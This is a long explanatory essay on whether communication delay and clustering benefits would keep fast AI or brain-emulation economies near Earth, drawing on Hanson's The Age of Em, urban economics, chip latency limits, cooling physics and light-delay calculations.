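# Would communication delay and the benefits of clustering keep AI and emulation economies near Earth?

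## The question and the ideas it depends on

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Age of Em* (2016) that artificial minds running much faster than human brains would crowd into a few dense, hot cities. A signal or shipment takes the same time to arrive however fast the receiver thinks, but a faster mind experiences a longer wait, so distance is a greater disadvantage for it. The same pressure might keep an early AI economy on or near Earth, and it might also leave most of the planet's land to the people who hold it now, though neither conclusion follows from the argument about cities alone.

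For a mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, waiting one second for an answer is like waiting 1,000 seconds, or almost 17 minutes, which is a long pause in a conversation. Waiting a day for a spare part is like waiting about two years and nine months.

The *speed-up* of a mind, s, is how many times faster than a human brain it runs; in this example s = 1,000. *Subjective time* is time as the fast mind experiences it, equal to clock time multiplied by s. *Latency* is the delay before a signal arrives. A *round trip* also includes the delay for the reply, as in the one-second wait above. *Near Earth* means Earth's surface and the orbits around it, but not the Moon, which is named separately. *Distant space* means the other planets and everything beyond them.

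### Emulations and the price of speed

Hanson's fast minds are brain emulations, or *ems*. An em is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. A *kilo-em* runs 1,000 times as fast as a human brain.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches the outputs of its original by any means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of biological detail. In their example, a language model trained on one person's diary would pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer would recall the memory or report that it had none.

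Running any such model faster takes more hardware, because the computer must do the same steps in less time. *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, by the research group AI Impacts, explains Hanson's reasoning with two ems, Anna and Ben. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory, since her brain holds no more than his. Cost is therefore roughly proportional to speed as long as computing is the main expense. For a very slow em, memory becomes the main expense, and slowing down further saves little. Hanson thinks cost probably stays proportional to speed for ems up to a million times faster or slower than a human brain.

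On that assumption, an hour of subjective time costs the same at any speed. Running one kilo-em for an hour costs as much as running a thousand human-speed ems for an hour, and either provides a thousand hours of thought. A buyer would choose the single fast em when the work is hard to divide, either because each step depends on the last or because one mind has to hold all of it. Hanson therefore expects managers and programmers to run fast, with each manager overseeing more people than a human manager can.

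People already pay for speed in this way. With *Fast mode*, customers of the AI company Anthropic get the same model at up to 2.5 times the usual output speed for a higher price. OpenAI sells a mode with the same name and the same maximum speedup. The technology news site The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* that Anthropic at first charged up to six times the standard rate per token (a token is a fragment of a word, the unit in which language models write). At six times the price per token and 2.5 times as many tokens per second, a customer pays 15 times as much per second, which is much worse than Hanson's proportion. Some of that may be markup. Anthropic recommended the mode for live debugging and other urgent work, where a person is usually waiting, and the standard speed for long runs in which the model works alone.

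Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out why speed gets expensive. For every token, the chips must read the model's parameters (the numbers that training fixes) out of memory. Spreading the model over N chips cuts each chip's share of the reading to 1/N. But the chips also have to combine their partial results several times in each layer of the model, and the number of hops between chips grows roughly with the square root of N. In simplified form, the time per token is

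T(N) = a(√N − 1) + b/N

where b is the time one chip would need to read the whole model, and a depends on the number of layers and on the delay of each hop, about a microsecond. More chips help until N reaches (2b/a)^(2/3). Past that point every added chip makes the model slower, whatever the budget. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, running on Nvidia's H100 chips, Erdil found an optimum of 26 chips and a ceiling of 234 tokens per second. For a model with the reported design of GPT-4 he found 173 chips and a ceiling of 56. In this simple version top speed costs only about three times the minimum per token. The spread is much wider in practice, which Erdil puts down to the limited amount of data that the links between chips can carry. Latency, then, already limits how fast one artificial mind can run, quite apart from how far it sits from the next one.

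For emulations the limit may be tighter still. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong memo, roughly estimates, with the help of an AI model, that one em would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. The chips would have to synchronise after every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At five times human speed that leaves 20 microseconds per step, which is just feasible. At a hundred times it leaves one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return, so there would be no time left for computation. The memo's ceiling of about five times human speed is far below the speed of a kilo-em. But it applies to chips designed for other work, while Hanson assumes hardware specialised for emulation, so the estimate is stronger evidence against kilo-ems on present machines than against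 kilo-ems in general.

### Why workers and firms crowd together

Duranton and Puga (2003) begin *Micro-foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies* by noting that buildings and pavement covered only 1.9% of the land area of the United States by 1992, yet almost all recent development was within a kilometre of earlier development. Differences in the land explain little of this pattern. The site of Chicago, for example, is not very different from emptier stretches of the Lake Michigan shore. Duranton and Puga also cite a theorem that David Starrett proved in 1978. If land is the same everywhere, moving goods costs something and nobody gains from producing at scale, then every place makes everything for itself, and there are no cities or trade. So cities need some gain from scale. Economists call the productivity gains from many workers or firms being close together *agglomeration economies*,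 and Duranton and Puga sort them into three mechanisms.

One benefit of clustering is sharing. A thousand people can share an ice rink that is expensive to build and run, but none of them can build a thousandth of a rink for private use. Firms share suppliers in much the same way. A larger industry can support more specialised suppliers, and each firm produces more when it has a wider choice of inputs. In Duranton and Puga's model, an industry with L workers produces L^(1+ε), where ε is positive and is larger when suppliers' products are harder to substitute for one another. Doubling the workforce therefore more than doubles output, even though no final producer gains an advantage from its own size.

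Matching is another mechanism. Where there are many employers and many workers, each side is more likely to find a partner, and the partner is more likely to fit. Each side also depends less on any one partner because it has alternatives. The last mechanism is learning. People in a crowded place come up with new ideas, pass them on, and build skills by working near others who already have them.

Economists agree fairly well on the size of the combined gain from clustering in human cities, but *The Economics of Urban Density* (Duranton and Puga, 2020) acknowledges that they know much less about how much each mechanism contributes. City planners can manage without knowing this, but the gap is a serious problem for analyzing an economy of artificial minds, because such minds might still benefit from one mechanism but not another.

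Crowding also has costs, called *congestion costs*, which offset some of the gains. Rents rise, traffic slows, and disease and pollution reach more people. Building upward relieves the shortage of land, but taller buildings cost more per square metre. Elevators also take up tenants' time. Duranton and Puga cite a finding that a typical high-rise tenant spends 23 minutes a day waiting for them or riding in them. A city of computers would have little need for elevators, but it would have to remove its *waste heat*, because nearly all the energy that computers and machines use turns into heat.

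A city tends to grow while each new arrival adds more to the benefits of clustering than to the costs of crowding, and to stop growing when the two balance. The net benefit rises with city size to a peak and then falls. The peak is fairly flat, according to Duranton and Puga, so a city somewhat too large or too small loses little. At sizes well past the peak, the net benefit may fall steeply, especially if the city cannot spread outward. Lower crowding costs would move the peak toward larger sizes, and Hanson's case for very large em cities depends on such a shift.

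Real cities do not necessarily reach their best size. Newcomers consider what they gain from their neighbours but not what their neighbours gain from them, which tends to make cities too small. They also ignore the delay they add to everyone else's journeys, which tends to make cities too large. A new site is also at a disadvantage because no firm wants to move there unless it expects others to come too. Anyone who wanted to found an industrial town on the Moon would face this problem as well as the cost of the rockets.

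### Hanson's scenario and its assumptions

Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. He has degrees in physics and philosophy and a doctorate in social science, and he spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. *The Age of Em* came out in 2016, and a revised and longer edition followed in 2018. In it, he assumes that emulations have become cheap and applies standard results from physics, computer science and economics to work out in detail what their world would be like.

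Hanson starts from several assumptions. Emulations, or ems, are the first cheap AI of human level, and other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive. Engineers can copy ems and run them at different speeds but understand them too poorly to make more than small tweaks to their design. Markets are competitive and regulation is light. Because anyone with spare hardware can add another worker, wages fall close to subsistence, which for an em means within about a factor of four of the cost of renting its hardware and utilities. From these assumptions Hanson derives an economy in which the kilo-em is typical, most ems live in a few enormous cities, and the *doubling time*, the time the economy takes to double its output, is a matter of weeks. The *opportunity cost* of a slow project, which is what its resources would have earned in their best other use, could then be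 very high.

Competition and light regulation matter for clustering at least as much as physics does. An em earning a subsistence wage cannot afford to live in a less productive place that it prefers. Regulation often keeps human cities less dense than economics alone would make them. Duranton and Puga report that 94% of residential land in San José is zoned for detached single-family houses. Hanson lists cities that are not dense enough among the likely market failures of the em world.

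### AI that does not copy brains

AI has since advanced by another route, as developers train neural networks on text and other data without scanning brains. Emulation lags far behind. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show individual synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, measures about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes emulation of a human brain as "likely a few decades away". The LessWrong memo's author expects AI of general human ability well before then, and puts the computing bill for one em at about $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 an hour for a senior professional.

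Hanson has nonetheless grown more confident. In the book he gave an unconditional chance of at least 5% that his analysis would usefully inform the future. In a later blog post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he raised that to 80%. He argues that mental work is too varied for any single team to suddenly invent software that does all of it better. He concludes that ems will find jobs whenever they arrive, and that his scenario stays relevant even if they earn only a tenth of world income. He may be right, but his forecast starts from the day an em costs no more than a median human worker, and it can come true without describing the AI economy that exists before that day.

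So the argument has to work for AIs that are not emulations of people. Parts of it carry over. The speed of light limits language models as it does ems, and Erdil's ceilings show that delay already limits such models. The gains from clustering are less certain. A company that can copy its best worker has little need of a large labour market to find a good match, and a trained skill can be sent anywhere as a file. The gains from sharing facilities seem more likely to carry over, because a power station, cooling plant or chip factory serves nearby users best whatever kind of mind they have. Hanson's ems can also be copied, so the doubt about clustering applies to his scenario too, though ems would at least keep the human habit of talking things over.

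### Three claims that can come apart

In a 2016 interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, Hanson said ems would crowd into a few compact cities and humans would keep the rest of the planet, "at least for a while". His answer combines claims that need separate evidence.

The claim that fast minds gain from being near one another rests partly on physics and partly on economics. The relevant evidence includes calculations of delay, studies of what nearness is worth to people, and the behaviour of industries in which machines already react faster than people can. This evidence doesn't show where the cluster would be, since a dense city on the Moon would also have short internal delays.

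The benefit to fast minds of being near Earth depends on what Earth has that other places lack: working factories, mines, power grids, customers, and many firms that have already settled there. Hanson expects fast minds to stay because they would be impatient. If transport across a single city seems slow to a kilo-em, a voyage between planets is hardly worth considering. Earth's limited capacity to shed heat and the abundant sunlight in space favor moving away, so this is a question for engineering studies and growth models.

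Compact cities are weak evidence that fast minds would leave human land alone, because that depends on how many resources those minds would use. American cities and roads cover a small part of the country, but the farms, forests and mines that supply them cover far more. A cluster of computers might occupy one valley and still need energy, minerals and cooling water from a whole continent. Strong reasons to stay near Earth could even make matters worse for human landholders, since an economy that does not get its materials elsewhere has to get them here. Even if fast minds did leave human land alone for a while, that may not be long, since Hanson thinks the whole em era might last only a year or two.

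## Economic theory: Hanson's model of emulation cities

In 1996, long before he wrote about ems living in cities, Hanson argued on an online mailing list that companies pay high prices for urban land because they want employees near one another and near suppliers and customers. The underlying reason, he argued, is that people want to meet face to face. His post, *Re: Econ of Etalk and Cities*, replied to another member's suggestion that cities save on infrastructure because signals, goods, fluids and electricity all have to travel. Hanson said this could not explain the price of urban land, since getting goods and fluids to the countryside costs only a little more than getting them to a city, while space in the city costs far more.

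Ems can meet in virtual reality without traveling, which seems to remove that reason to cluster. Hanson therefore has to show that ems avoid the main disadvantage of crowding and still benefit from being close together.

### How em cities could outgrow human ones

According to Hanson's *Brain emulation economies* (2015), each time a city's population doubles, crime per person rises by 12%, AIDS cases by 17% and the cost of traffic congestion by 34%, while productivity per person rises by about 10%. At these rates, as a town of 10,000 grows into a city of ten million, which takes ten doublings, congestion costs per person grow about 19-fold and productivity per person about 2.6-fold. Congestion is a small cost in a town, but it grows much faster than the other costs or productivity, and Hanson thinks it is what limits city size now.

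Hanson also compares how people are distributed across towns of different sizes. In the farming era, towns of a given size together held only about 75% as many people as towns half that size. After ten doublings in size, the total was only about 6% as large, so most farmers lived in the smallest places. In rich countries today, the total stays about the same with each doubling, up to the largest city a nation can fill. Hanson attributes the change to industry, which lowered the costs of crime, disease and transport and raised the gains from specialization and innovation.

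Ems could lower those costs further, because well-designed computers can be very secure against theft, assault and infection, and ems can meet by exchanging signals without moving their brains. If the ratio rose from 100% to 125%, cities ten doublings up the scale would together hold about nine times as many people as those at the bottom. Most of the population would then live in the largest possible cities. Hanson expects a handful of huge, dense cities, or even a single one, with city and nation becoming the same thing.

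Some physical traffic would remain. In a talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), Hanson guessed that about 80% of em work would be office work in virtual reality and 20% would need a physical body. His blog post *Em City By Combo Auction* puts most of the physical work, such as mining, harvesting and manufacturing, outside the city centre. The centre holds computers, their power, cooling and structural supports, and passages for swapping worn-out parts.

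Data traffic can congest too. Hanson expects a high premium on bandwidth in the inner city, and in *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, he expects communication to become more expensive relative to computing and memory as the em era goes on. His argument therefore depends on the assumption that congestion rises much less steeply for cables than for roads. That seems likely, since a cable takes far less room than a street and can run at any height.

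*A City Is A Village Of Villages*, another of Hanson's posts, estimates the size of such a city from a historical pattern. Foragers lived in bands of about 30, farmers in communities of about 1,000, and people in industrial societies live in metropolitan areas of about a million. Each number is roughly the square of the one before, so the next would be about a trillion. Three data points are weak evidence, and Hanson acknowledges that the pattern has to break down soon afterwards, because communities of a trillion trillion would need far more growth than one era provides. He says he had already reached a similar estimate from how little space ems take up and how little they need to travel. A trillion is twenty doublings beyond a million, so even a small error in the gain or cost per doubling would change the estimate enormously.

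### Sorting by speed

If an hour of thought costs the same at any speed, it isn't clear what would stop all ems from running as fast as possible. Hardware would allow speeds far above 1,000 times human speed. Human nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals in circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, more than a million times as fast as the quickest fibre. In *Scales*, the book's chapter on speeds and sizes, Hanson defines a "top cheap" speed as the highest at which cost is nearly proportional to speed.

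Distance limits em speed. By Hanson's figures, kilo-ems can hold a natural virtual meeting if they are within 15 kilometres of each other, and doubling their speed halves that distance. A kilo-em can therefore just about meet with others anywhere in a large city without moving. This is easy for slower ems, but faster ems can reach only part of the city.

Ems also have a reason not to run too slowly, because Hanson expects those slower than kilo-ems to find their jobs changing before their careers end. If the economy doubles every month, a kilo-em lives through about 83 subjective years per doubling, which is longer than a human career. An em at 100 times human speed lives through only about eight, so it would have to retrain repeatedly. In *Variations*, Hanson puts the usual speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed.

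He also thinks that typical speeds may slowly decline, because a growing city becomes wider and signals take longer to cross it. The decline would be slow only if hardware became denser almost as fast as the economy grew, or if growth spread over more cities. If a city's volume doubled every month, with equal growth in every direction and no increase in density, its width would double every three months and be 16 times as great after a year. Ems who wanted to keep meeting across the whole city would then have to run at a sixteenth of their old speed.

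Ordinary land economics explains why the faster ems end up near the centre. Let an em make m exchanges with others in each subjective hour, and let each reply arrive after a delay of d in clock time. For every subjective hour of work, the em then waits

m × s × d

in subjective time, where s is its speed-up. Take 60 exchanges an hour and a delay of a ten-thousandth of a second. A kilo-em waits six seconds for each hour of work, and an em eight times as fast waits 48 seconds. Since an hour of thought needs the same amount of hardware at either speed, the faster em loses more per unit of space it occupies. It will pay more rent for a place that shortens the delay. In his 2012 talk Hanson described the result as concentric circles, with very fast ems in the middle and slower ones outside, and he noted that this makes speed more expensive than the hardware alone would.

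In the book, city centres still host faster ems and those whose tasks depend heavily on others, but the very fastest are often at the edge. The formula suggests why. A mega-em, which runs a million times as fast as a human, would wait 100 minutes for each hour of work in the same example. It would stop having conversations across the city, and an em that talks only to a few colleagues in the same building gains little from a central site. Hanson imagines very fast individuals or small teams who spend their subjective lifetimes building one piece of software. They could do that anywhere with power and cooling.

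Ems would also fall into groups by speed. Hanson explains in his post *Fast Em Bosses* that ems who talk often benefit from thinking at similar speeds. If one em runs eight times as fast as another, a ten-second remark by the slower one lasts 80 seconds for the listener. In the book, Hanson settles on a ratio of about eight between neighbouring groups, and he suggests that cities may divide into regions for different speeds. He used a ratio of 16 in the 2012 talk, so the existence of groups is a firmer part of the model than their spacing.

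Hanson proposes allocating this space through a combinatorial auction, in which each bidder makes an offer for a package and pays only if the whole package is available. A bid could specify a volume and its shape, an amount of power and cooling, a limit on vibration, and the communication distance from particular other residents. A firm that wants to move only if its partners move too could say so in its bid. This addresses the problem Duranton and Puga describe, that nobody wants to be the first to settle a new site.

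The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander liked the book but distrusted this kind of step. In his *Book Review*, he objects that Hanson often assumes competition will lead people to the best institutions, and compares this to a 1900 forecast that English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. Without efficient auctions, an em city would still have a centre and an edge, but neighbours would be badly matched, and the city might stop growing well short of its best size.

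### Whether cheap communication would scatter ems instead

Under one of Hanson's blog posts on the future of cities, a reader argued that cheap communication should encourage ems to spread out, and that they might not need cities unless they ran fast enough to notice the delay of light. Hanson answered that communication is a form of transport, so ems still have a reason to cluster as long as it costs less to communicate with someone nearby, counting the cost of delay. Another reader imagined ems stored in a few data centres and controlling distant machines over a network, but Hanson considers tightly clustered data centres to be cities.

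His reply is correct about the direction of the effect but omits its size. Any saving from being close together is a reason to cluster, but rent and cooling are reasons to spread out. If an em moves 1,500 kilometres from its colleagues to find cheaper power, each exchange takes at least a hundredth of a second longer. With 60 exchanges per subjective hour, an em at human speed loses 0.6 seconds each hour, which even a small saving in rent would outweigh. An em at a hundred times human speed loses a minute. A kilo-em loses ten minutes, about a sixth of its working time, and its conversations also stop feeling natural.

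The argument therefore depends mostly on the reader's exception. For slow ems, the model removes both the congestion that limits cities and the meetings that, in Hanson's 1996 account, create them. Slow ems would need another reason to be in a city, such as shared power stations and repair shops, or bosses who run faster than they do. Fast ems have their own reason to cluster, so the large, dense cities depend on the typical em being fast. An economy of minds near human speed could spread across a continent with little loss. Hanson's two pressures on speed make his kilo-ems plausible within his scenario, but one of them is a monthly doubling time, among the most disputed numbers in the book.

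### Why the cities are hot

Rents near the centre would encourage building higher and deeper, as they do now, and using denser hardware. In the book's chapter *Infrastructure*, Hanson expects central computers to perform more operations per unit of volume, even where such devices cost proportionally more. Lighter devices would go higher up, to save on supporting structure. Whole districts might be under covers or domes that control dust, humidity and vibration, and the conditions inside could be toxic to people.

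Hanson bases his estimate of a city's cooling costs on the physics of computing. Overwriting a bit erases information, and thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for each erasure. In *A Future Of Pipes* (2013) he estimated that chips would reach that minimum around 2035. After that, the energy per operation can fall further only with *reversible* designs, which rarely erase bits. A reversible gate has to change state gently, so it erases less when it runs slowly. At half the speed, it erases half as many bits per operation and performs half as many operations per second, so it uses a quarter of the power.

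That gives a simple trade-off. In this calculation only, s is the speed of a processor, not the speed-up of a mind. Let p be the cost of owning one processor for a given time, and let q set the price of energy and cooling. A processor costs p + q·s² and does s units of computing, so the cost per unit is

p/s + q·s

Running faster spreads the cost of the hardware over more work but raises the energy cost of each unit of work. The total cost per unit is lowest where its slope, −p/s² + q, equals zero, which means p = q·s². At that speed, the hardware cost, p/s, equals the energy and cooling cost, q·s, so each is half of the total whatever the two prices are, and the lowest cost per unit is 2√(pq). With p = 4 and q = 1, for example, the best speed is 2, and each unit of computing costs 2 for hardware plus 2 for energy and cooling. At half or twice that speed, the total rises from 4 to 5.

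The split is even only if a processor's power use rises with the square of its speed. If it rose with the cube, the same method would give two-thirds for hardware and one-third for energy and cooling. Brains do many things in parallel, so a fast em can run on a very large number of slow processors.

Hanson infers from the even budget split that cooling pipes would take up roughly half of the city's volume. He expects engineers to find compact ways to generate and carry energy but to keep removing heat by pushing cool fluid past the hardware, so the main expense would be the pipes and the space they fill. This inference is looser than the algebra, because the energy half of the budget also pays for power stations, which may stand outside the city, and the same sum of money buys very different volumes of pipe and processor.

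The hardware is hot because of how the city is cooled. Hanson suggests pumping in a slurry of ice and drawing off water near boiling point, which means the hardware is also that hot. A wide temperature range saves space because each kilogram of coolant carries away more heat. A kilogram of water that warms by 10 °C carries away about 42 kilojoules, while a kilogram of slurry that starts half frozen and leaves at 100 °C carries away almost 590, about 14 times as much. The city therefore needs far less flow for the same cooling, although making the ice costs money. Hanson's earlier sketch had air cooling at the edge of the city, water further in, and perhaps molten salt near the centre, where the hardware would be hotter than boiling water.

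### Whether cooling limits the size of a city

Doubling a city's width, depth and height gives it eight times the volume to cool but only four times the surface through which fluid can enter and leave. Hanson proposes cooling the city with a branching network of pipes, like the one that supplies blood to a body. Large pipes enter at the edge and split into smaller and smaller ones until cool fluid passes near every computer, and a matching network collects the hot fluid. When the city's volume doubles, the existing branches stay as they are and one larger size of pipe feeds them. Each new size takes up about the same fraction of the volume as the last, so the share of volume that goes to pipes grows with the logarithm of the city's volume, rising by the same number of percentage points with every doubling. The loss of pressure along the pipes grows in the same way.

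Economists often model a city's output as its level of activity raised to a power slightly above one, and any such power eventually outgrows a logarithm. Hanson concludes that the extra value of a larger city can easily cover the cost of cooling it.

As an example with invented pipe figures, suppose pipes fill 20% of a small em city, and each doubling of the city's volume adds two percentage points to that share. Each doubling also makes every unit of hardware 10% more productive, the figure Hanson uses for people. The outputs below are relative to the first row.

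| Doublings | Volume | Share taken by pipes | Output per unit of hardware | Output per unit of city volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 22% | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 4 | 24% | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 32 | 30% | 1.61 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 40% | 2.59 | 1.95 |
| 20 | 1 million | 60% | 6.73 | 3.36 |
| 30 | 1 billion | 80% | 17.4 | 4.36 |
| 35 | 34 billion | 90% | 28.1 | 3.51 |
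| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 100% | – | 0 |

For the first 30 doublings, the city gets more out of each cubic metre as it grows, even though pipes take up a growing share of the space. After that, the space lost to pipes outweighs the gains from growth, and after 40 doublings no room is left for computers.

A reader of Hanson's blog raised this objection, arguing that a share that keeps rising must at some size fill the whole city. The reply in the comments on *City Travel Scaling* was that this holds only if nothing but pipe volume changes. Engineers can also raise the pressure, for instance, so the cost still grows with the logarithm and the city can grow indefinitely. The first half of that reply is sound, but indefinite growth is harder to accept because, in turbulent flow, doubling the speed of the fluid in a given pipe takes about eight times the pumping power.

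How much the objection matters depends on how much each doubling adds to the pipes' share of the city's volume, which Hanson does not give in his post. If each doubling adds two percentage points, the limit is too remote to worry about. If it adds five, in the same example, output per cubic metre peaks after five or six doublings and pipes fill the city after 16. The 10% gain is also uncertain at this scale. No one has seen a city twenty doublings larger than one of a million people, and ems who can copy their best worker may gain less from a large labour market than people do.

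Animals may be a counterexample. Large animals use less energy per kilogram than small ones, with 16 times the mass requiring only about eight times the energy. The physicist Geoffrey West attributes this pattern to the limits of the pipes that carry blood. If cities of computers followed the same law, hardware in a city 1,000 times larger would have to run at less than a fifth of the power per unit of volume. In *City Travel Scaling*, Hanson says he distrusts West's explanation, and that if it is right, evolution never found the better piping designs that engineers now know. Engineers also have options that animals lack, such as near-boiling coolant, but the comparison is still a reason to want a worked design for a large city before relying on the logarithm.

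Hanson says his conclusion requires large reservoirs of cool fluid, such as air or water, nearby. Pipes only move heat to the edge of the city, where something has to absorb it. On Earth this favours coasts, large rivers and cold climates, until the total heat reaches the limit of what the planet can shed. The general argument for clustering would apply on any world, but the cooling part requires a place like Earth. The Moon, for example, has almost no air and no liquid water.

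### Slow goods, local production and space travel

Virtual reality cannot speed up the delivery of goods. A kilo-em waits almost six subjective weeks for a part that takes an hour to cross the city. In the summary of his chapter on cities, Hanson concludes that such slow transport encourages "very local production" and hugely discourages space travel. In a review of the book, Alexander points out that a kilo-em passenger would spend forty subjective days on a hypersonic airliner that flew from New York to Los Angeles in an hour. By the same arithmetic, a three-day trip to the Moon would last eight subjective years, and a seven-month trip to Mars nearly six centuries.

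The journey would be easier for an em than those figures suggest, because it could switch itself off for the trip or run slowly. At a thousandth of human speed, seven months would feel like about five hours. In the 2012 talk, Hanson pointed out that a mind could also be sent as data over a communication line and loaded into a body at the other end. Once there is suitable hardware on Mars, an em can get there as fast as a radio signal.

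One of the two remaining disadvantages for those who stay behind is the wait for things they need, which feels longer the faster they run. This is a good reason to make spare parts and new computers inside the city, and a further reason for the city to be large, since it then has room for more of its own suppliers. Some work must still happen elsewhere, because ore has to be mined where it is found, and Hanson himself describes ems mining and harvesting outside the centre. Stockpiles and early orders would also make the wait for regular deliveries much less of a problem.

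The other part is the opportunity cost, which depends on how fast the economy grows and hardly at all on how fast anyone thinks. If the economy doubles every month, it grows 128-fold during a seven-month trip to Mars, and whatever the ship was meant to supply may no longer be wanted. Alexander says long-distance trade is rare in Hanson's world because goods could be almost worthless by the time they arrive. For space travel, the opportunity cost matters more than the subjective wait, because an investor can shorten the wait by thinking more slowly, but the capital still earns nothing in the meantime.

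Even so, the argument favours staying close to existing industry, which is on Earth at the start of the em era. The model's only other reason to prefer Earth is its air and water.

### Doubts about growth and detail

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". Hanson bases the claim partly on 3D printers that can print about half of their own components in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in five weeks. Caplan replies on Econlib that hundreds of bottlenecks slow this kind of growth in practice, including zoning and other regulation, natural resources and location. He adds that if ems were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at their usual pace. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

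If the growth rate only doubled, much of the case against space travel would fail. Hanson puts the present doubling time at about 15 years, so it would fall to about seven and a half. The economy would then grow by between 5% and 6% during a seven-month voyage, which a worthwhile project could easily absorb. The lower limit on em speed would also disappear, since even an em at human speed would see the economy double only a few times in a career. Fast ems would still benefit from being close together, because that benefit depends on signal delay and not on growth.

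Zoning threatens the cities more directly. A government could refuse to allow a dense, hot city half filled with pipes, however profitable it was. Hanson answers that places would compete to host the first em centres, and that the winners might accept large changes in their institutions. Caplan expects that answer and is unpersuaded, because even the most welcoming governments have plenty of rules, especially for technologies that threaten those in power. But Hanson needs only one place to allow such a city, since an economy that doubled quickly there would soon outweigh all the others. If growth is as slow as Caplan thinks, a single permissive place matters much less.

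Alexander remarks in passing that Hanson tries to predict a weird amount of detail, including two pages on future swear words. Hanson defends such forecasting by citing past successes, but Alexander notes that most of them looked only 10 to 30 years ahead and predicted single quantities, such as population size. The one comparable in scope is a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins, and Alexander judges only eight of its 28 predictions even somewhat correct. According to the review, Hanson expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held.

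Doubts about detail affect some parts of the city model more than others. A faster mind loses more to a given delay as a matter of arithmetic, with no forecast needed. The number of cities, the ratio of eight between speed groups and the half-share for pipes each depend on several guesses all being right, and a forecaster with Watkins's record would get most of these figures wrong.

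## Physical calculation: how far apart fast minds can work together

How far apart two fast minds can work depends on the speed of light, on how fast they run and on how long they are willing to wait. Suppose one of them puts a question to a partner at distance d, who answers at once. The signal has to cover 2d, which takes 2d/c in clock time, where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A mind with speed-up s experiences a wait of 2ds/c. If τ (the Greek letter tau) is the longest round trip it will tolerate, in subjective time, its partner can be no farther away than

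d = c·τ/(2s)

Hanson expects virtual meetings to work well when the delay is shorter than a person's reaction time. With τ = 0.1 second and s = 1,000, the rule gives his figure of 15 kilometres for kilo-ems. Keith Henson, an engineer active in the space-settlement movement after the Apollo landings, took two subjective seconds as the limit for a conversation like a telephone call (*Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, 2012). With his assumed speed-up of a million, the rule gives 300 metres.

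Both distances are upper limits. Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which cuts Hanson's 15 kilometres to 10. Real cables also bend and pass through switches, which adds further delay.

The table gives round-trip times over longer distances. They are calculated for a straight path through air or space, except for the fibre route, which follows the Earth's surface.

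| Route | Distance each way | Clock time | Subjective time, s = 1,000 | Subjective time, s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across a city | 15 km | 0.0001 s | 0.1 s | 1 min 40 s |
| To the far side of Earth by fibre | 20,000 km | 0.2 s | 3 min 20 s | 2.3 days |
| Low orbit, directly overhead | 550 km | 0.0037 s | 3.7 s | 1 hour |
| Geostationary orbit | 35,800 km | 0.24 s | 4 min | 2.8 days |
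| The Moon | 384,000 km | 2.6 s | 43 min | 30 days |
| Mars at its nearest | 55 million km | 6 min | 4.2 days | 11.6 years |
| Mars at its farthest | 401 million km | 45 min | 31 days | 85 years |
| The nearest star | 4.25 light-years | 8.5 years | 8,500 years | 8.5 million years |

A signal reaches low orbit sooner than it reaches much of the Earth's surface. A round trip by fibre between New York and Los Angeles takes about ten times as long as one to a satellite overhead. For a kilo-em, any point on Earth is a few subjective minutes away and the Moon is less than an hour away. For a mind a thousand times faster than a kilo-em, the other side of the planet is days away.

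The tolerated delay affects the maximum distance as much as the speed-up does, since doubling the delay doubles the distance and doubling the speed-up halves it. Hanson's and Henson's standards for tolerable delay differ by a factor of 20, and much ordinary work can be done with far longer delays than either allows.

| Kind of exchange | Longest round trip (subjective) | Distance, s = 1,000 | Distance, s = 1,000,000 |
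|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting in a shared virtual room | 0.1 s | 15 km | 15 m |
| Telephone-like conversation | 2 s | 300 km | 300 m |
| Message answered within an hour | 1 hour | 540,000 km | 540 km |
| Message answered within a day | 1 day | 13 million km | 13,000 km |
| Letter answered within a month | 30 days | 390 million km | 390,000 km |

A kilo-em that can wait an hour for an answer could have colleagues on the Moon. If it consulted them 60 times in each hour of work, it would spend 43 hours waiting for every hour worked. If it needed an answer only once in 40 hours of work, waiting would add less than 2% to its time. The distance rule therefore sets the size of a group that talks constantly, but it is a much weaker guide to the size of an economy, because most pairs of people in an economy never talk.

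### Henson's spheres in the ocean

Henson expected uploaded humans to compete to think faster until they reached the limits of their hardware. He argued that intelligence is sexually attractive, and that people seem intelligent partly by thinking faster than those they want to impress. He put the brain's equivalent clock rate at about 200 cycles per second. Since 200 million cycles per second is slow for a chip, he considered a million-fold speed-up moderate and thought the limit might be 100 times higher.

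Some transhumanists had imagined surrounding a star with computers. Henson came to think that impractical because signals would take too long to cross such a structure. He expected population centres to shrink to a few hundred metres across and sink into the deep ocean, where cold water is plentiful.

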